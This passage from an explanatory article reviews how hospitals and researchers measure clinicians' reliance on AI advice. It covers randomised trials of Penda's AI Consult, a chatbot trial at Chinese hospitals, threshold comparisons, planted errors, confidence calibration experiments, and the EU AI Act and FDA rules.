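| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The signals were informative, but a fifth of the visits with a green signal for diagnosis still had a diagnostic error. The figures include visits in which the software hid the signal, so they indicate how far green can be trusted but not how much clinicians relied on it. Comparing errors in visits with visible and hidden green signals would test that reliance. The ratings are also rough, because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

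### Recording the first judgement

Knowing whether the professional or the AI was right doesn't tell us whether the advice changed the professional's mind. In laboratory studies, researchers can find out by recording the professional's own answer before showing the AI's. Clinic staff may not have time for this, and a rushed physician may enter anything to get to the AI's answer. Committing to an answer first can also change how much people rely on the advice, as it seemed to do in the experiment on predicting re-arrest.

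AI Consult largely avoids the extra work because it runs only when a clinician finishes a field and moves on. Her first entry is her own judgement, and the log contains both that entry and any revision. Korom and colleagues used these records to see whether clinicians needed correcting less often over time. The share of visits whose first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% in under three months among clinicians with AI Consult, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it.

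Korom and colleagues think clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to write in a note to avoid alerts. For example, Penda had instructed the model to give a red signal whenever vital signs were missing, so a clinician could prevent some red signals just by filling in the form. Filling it in may also benefit patients, because a clinician has to measure a temperature to record it honestly.

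### Withholding advice at random

A hospital can also hide the AI's advice in randomly chosen cases, as the Dane County researchers did with judges' risk scores. The most useful comparison concerns the cases in which the AI is wrong:

$$\text{overreliance due to the advice} = P(\text{same error} \mid \text{advice shown}) - P(\text{same error} \mid \text{advice hidden})$$

In the simulated consultations in Spain, this difference was 17 points, though it could have been due to chance. Doing the same subtraction for cases where the AI is right shows how much its advice helps. Both calculations need a reliable way to tell which advice was wrong, and enough cases of wrong advice to count.

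Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. About half the clinicians were randomly assigned to have AI Consult. For the others, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one part still had a red signal at the end.

At first, the left-in-red rate was 35% to 40% both for clinicians with AI Consult and for those without it. Clinicians had to acknowledge every red alert before continuing, so every alert would have been logged as acknowledged even though the alerts were changing very little. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and set out to get clinicians to act on them. Respected colleagues explained the tool's strengths and limits, and managers discussed real cases in which it had helped. Clinicians learned how their left-in-red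 rates compared with their peers'. Penda also made the software faster. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the rest.

A log of only the visits with AI Consult would have overstated how often clinicians acted on its alerts. By the end of the study, about 35% of these visits began with a red signal and 20% ended with one, which suggests that clinicians resolved around 43% of the alerts. But in the group whose alerts were hidden, the share also fell during the visit, from 45–50% to 40%. Between a tenth and a fifth of red signals therefore seem to have cleared without anyone seeing them, probably because clinicians finished their notes. This is a rough estimate, because a visit can begin with a red signal for one reason and end with one for another.

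During the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. In the first month, before Penda's campaign, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been chance. This is some of the best field evidence that an organisation can change reliance on an AI without replacing the model, but it is much weaker evidence about beliefs, because the campaign combined information about the tool with coaching, social pressure and faster software.

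The left-in-red rate also measures obedience, because a clinician can lower hers by following every red alert, including the wrong ones. Penda's comparisons rewarded her for doing so. This was probably a reasonable risk, given how good the physicians later found the advice to be. A hospital that ran the same campaign for a worse tool would be training its staff to over-rely on it. OpenAI, whose model AI Consult uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

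The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues had a different funder and offered clinicians no extra incentive to follow the tool. It analysed 9,347 patients seen by 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest difference in rarer outcomes, such as hospital admission or death, would take more than 100,000 patients.

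Experts rated the notes of clinicians with AI Consult more highly for diagnosis and treatment. However, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be the model's own wording.

### Looking for a chatbot's traces in the notes

If clinicians copy an AI's text, their notes should start to look different. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences in a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot for about three and a half minutes. The chatbot then wrote a report with each patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read just before the consultation.

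Tao and colleagues took 576 notes about patients who had used the chatbot and 300 about patients who hadn't. They trained a language model on two-thirds of the notes to tell the groups apart, then tested it on the rest. Its F1 score was 0.57. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of chatbot users' notes that the model found with how often it was right when it labeled a note as a chatbot user's. With this mix of notes, coin flips would also score about 0.57. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

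The overall pattern in the 576 notes is good evidence that physicians didn't copy the chatbot's text wholesale, but the researchers had made copying difficult by showing the report only on the patient's phone. A physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis from the chatbot and wrote it down in her own words could easily go undetected. Rare mistakes could too, because if the chatbot misled physicians about one patient in 50, only about 12 notes would be affected, too few to change the pattern.

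The researchers also compared the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments in each group. These counts would not reveal whether a physician had replaced a correct diagnosis with the chatbot's wrong one, because the total would stay the same. Roughly a quarter to a third of the notes also had nothing in the section that the researchers wanted to compare with the chatbot's report.

Other results from the trial suggest that the chatbot did influence the consultations. They lasted 3.1 minutes on average when patients had used it independently, compared with 4.4 minutes without it. Physicians may have avoided repetition, or they may have skipped questions they should have asked. Of the 111 physicians, 63 found the chatbot useful for their decisions and named its suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features. When a physician recorded a diagnosis, it agreed with the chatbot's at least 92%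 of the time, which could mean that both were usually right or that physicians usually followed the chatbot.

To separate these explanations, researchers could have every patient talk to the chatbot but show its report to the physician in only a random half of cases. They could then compare how often the physician's diagnosis matched the chatbot's with and without the report, counting right and wrong diagnoses separately.

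### Cases just above and below a threshold

Hospitals that won't randomise alerts can sometimes measure an alert's effect on physicians' decisions by comparing patients just above and below its cut-off. Suppose a system flags a possible blood clot when its risk score reaches 60. Patients who score 59 and 61 should be almost equally likely to have a clot, so any sharp difference in how physicians treat them is probably due to the flag.

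Say that 1,000 patients fall just below the cut-off and 1,000 just above it. Physicians scan 300 of the first group and find 30 clots, and scan 480 of the second and find 36. The flag led to about 180 more scans and 6 more clots:

$$\frac{36 - 30}{480 - 300} \approx 3.3\%$$

The first 300 scans found a clot 10% of the time. Physicians therefore seem to order scans for flagged patients they would otherwise have had good reason to send home. This is overreliance if a 3.3% chance of a clot is too low to justify a scan.

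Robert Gallo and colleagues (2024) used this method at Stanford to study software that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Patients with scores just above the alert threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to need intensive care or an emergency team, or to have a cardiac arrest, than those just below it. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 20 points, because fewer than 1,000 of nearly 10,000 patients had scores close enough to the threshold to be compared. It also reflects the whole programme, in which an alert prompted nurses and physicians to confer, so it doesn't show how well they judged individual alerts.

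The method fails if staff can nudge a score across the cutoff, or if another rule takes effect at the same score. It also provides no information about patients with very high or very low scores, for whom the AI seems most certain and a confident error might do the most harm.

### Planting errors and taking the AI away

The surest way to get cases with known errors is to create them. Airport security software routinely inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, records whether the screener notices, and then tells the screener that the weapon was not real. A radiology department could similarly take old scans with known diagnoses, add deliberately wrong AI marks, and mix them into the day's work.

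A false recommendation about a real patient is much harder to defend, because someone might act on it before anyone corrects it. The safest approach is to use past or invented cases and tell the clinician the truth as soon as she answers, before anything reaches a patient. Even then, the test takes time away from real patients, and a radiologist who knows about it may mistake a real alarm for a planted one or read more carefully than usual. If half the AI's marks are wrong, as in the Pakistan trials with planted errors, she would be right to trust it less.

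A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often someone catches them. If a radiologist catches 8 out of 10, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Estimating a detection rate to within about 10 points would take around 60 planted errors, which is a lot for one person but manageable for a department.

None of this shows whether professionals could still do the job without the AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this among experienced endoscopists in Poland whose centres had introduced AI that highlights growths called adenomas during colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% after several months of using it for some procedures.

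That is a fall of about a fifth, which suggests a loss of skill or attention. But the researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with AI, and other changes, such as in patient mix or workload, might explain part of the fall. The result is also weak evidence about automation bias while the AI is on, because an endoscopist could examine the bowel less carefully without AI and still correctly reject its false alarms when using it.

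By contrast, Korom and colleagues reported learning at Penda, where clinicians' first entries improved while they had the tool. The two results are compatible. AI Consult commented after a clinician had made her own decision, while the colonoscopy software marked growths as the endoscopist searched. Advice given afterwards may work more like teaching. To test this, Penda would have to turn the tool off for some trained users and have physicians rate their visits.

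### Showing how sure the AI is

When measurements show that people rely on an AI too much or too little, one common remedy is to show them its confidence in each answer, so that they know to check when the figure is low. This requires confidence to be well calibrated, so that, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Many AI systems, including LLMs, are poorly calibrated.

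In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each AI suggestion was labelled high, medium or low confidence. When the label fitted (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. When the label was the wrong way round, accuracy rose by 2 points.

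Misleading labels did more harm by making people reject good advice than by making them accept bad advice. On an index where 1 means that people who were initially wrong rejected right advice as often as they accepted it, participants scored 6.29 when the label was misleading and 0.54 when it wasn't. Their response was sensible, since a low label is supposed to be a reason for doubt, but the label was misleading on seven of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, so participants had good reason to distrust the labels.

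One possible solution is to tell people that the labels are unreliable. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, using an AI that identified US cities from photographs. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the first experiment, only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. In the second, new participants learned at the start whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and got feedback on ten practice photographs.

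| People with the overconfident AI | No explanation | With explanation and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that it was overconfident | 26% | 74% |
| Average trust in its predictions | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Misuse rate (following wrong advice) | 41% | 32% |
| Disuse rate (rejecting right advice) | 73% | 80% |
| Improvement in accuracy with the AI | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The explanation changed people's perceptions as intended, and they followed less of the wrong advice. But they also rejected more of the correct advice, and the small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. People with the well-calibrated AI improved by about 12 points in both experiments, so poor calibration still limited how much people improved, even when they knew about it.

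Participants who used the underconfident AI learned that it was right more often than its stated confidence implied, which is a reason to trust its predictions more. But their trust in its predictions was lower than in the first experiment (4.4 compared with 5.0), and their accuracy improved no more than it had there. They seem to have taken the AI's inaccurate confidence as a sign that its answers were unreliable too. Li and colleagues ran the two experiments separately, so some of the differences between them could have other causes, but the lower trust is hard to explain as a rational response.

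Giving users a corrected confidence figure might work better than telling them the system is overconfident. A physician who reads "when this system says 80%, it is right 70% of the time" can act on that figure, while "this system is overconfident" mainly gives her a reason to dislike the system. Li's team did not compare the two messages.

People can also learn to correct for an AI's miscalibrated confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's confidence in each of 50 answers, asked them to guess whether the answer was right, and gave them the result immediately. With an overconfident AI, the accuracy of their guesses rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about as high as with a well-calibrated AI. When the scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn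 the pattern.

These participants learned under ideal conditions. The task gave them no information except the AI's confidence, so they had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's, and they got feedback within seconds. A physician who learns the truth about one flagged patient in five would need 250 flagged patients to get as much feedback, and much of it would arrive weeks late. She might learn faster if the hospital regularly sent her a list of the AI's confidence scores and the final diagnoses.

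Anyone trying to correct people's trust in a system also needs to check their decisions. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of earlier studies, found that reliance doesn't consistently fall when people report less trust. Even when it does fall, a hospital needs to know which advice people have stopped following, and average scores like those from the coloured-light trial can't show that.

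### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it. High-risk systems include many AI medical devices, software that scores people's creditworthiness and tools that help judges research the facts and the law, but not lawyers' own research tools.

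Article 14 does not require anyone to measure reliance. A company could comply by warning and training users, though the physicians in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of training and still did much worse when the advice contained errors. Other parts of the Act require logs, stated accuracy levels and monitoring of the system's performance in use. A company could include reliance in that monitoring, but the Act does not specify how to measure it or how much overreliance is acceptable. If the logs contain only recommendations and decisions, the company can calculate little more than an override rate.

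These duties have also been delayed. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law took effect in July. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as in credit scoring and courts, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

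In the United States, reliance helps determine which decision support software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. US law exempts software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

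The FDA's nonbinding guidance on these conditions, revised in January 2026, concerns what the software is intended to do and what it explains to the user. A developer can meet the last condition by describing the software's data, logic and evidence, without showing that physicians read the description or that it changes how often they accept wrong advice. The revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate. This may spare physicians a list of pointless alternatives, but it gives them less to compare the recommendation with.

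Software that reads scans doesn't qualify for the exemption for decision support software, so most radiology AI remains a medical device. Developers sometimes give the FDA results from studies that compare radiologists' accuracy with and without the AI. Those studies usually take place before the product goes on sale, and the guidance on decision support doesn't require hospitals or developers to measure reliance afterwards.
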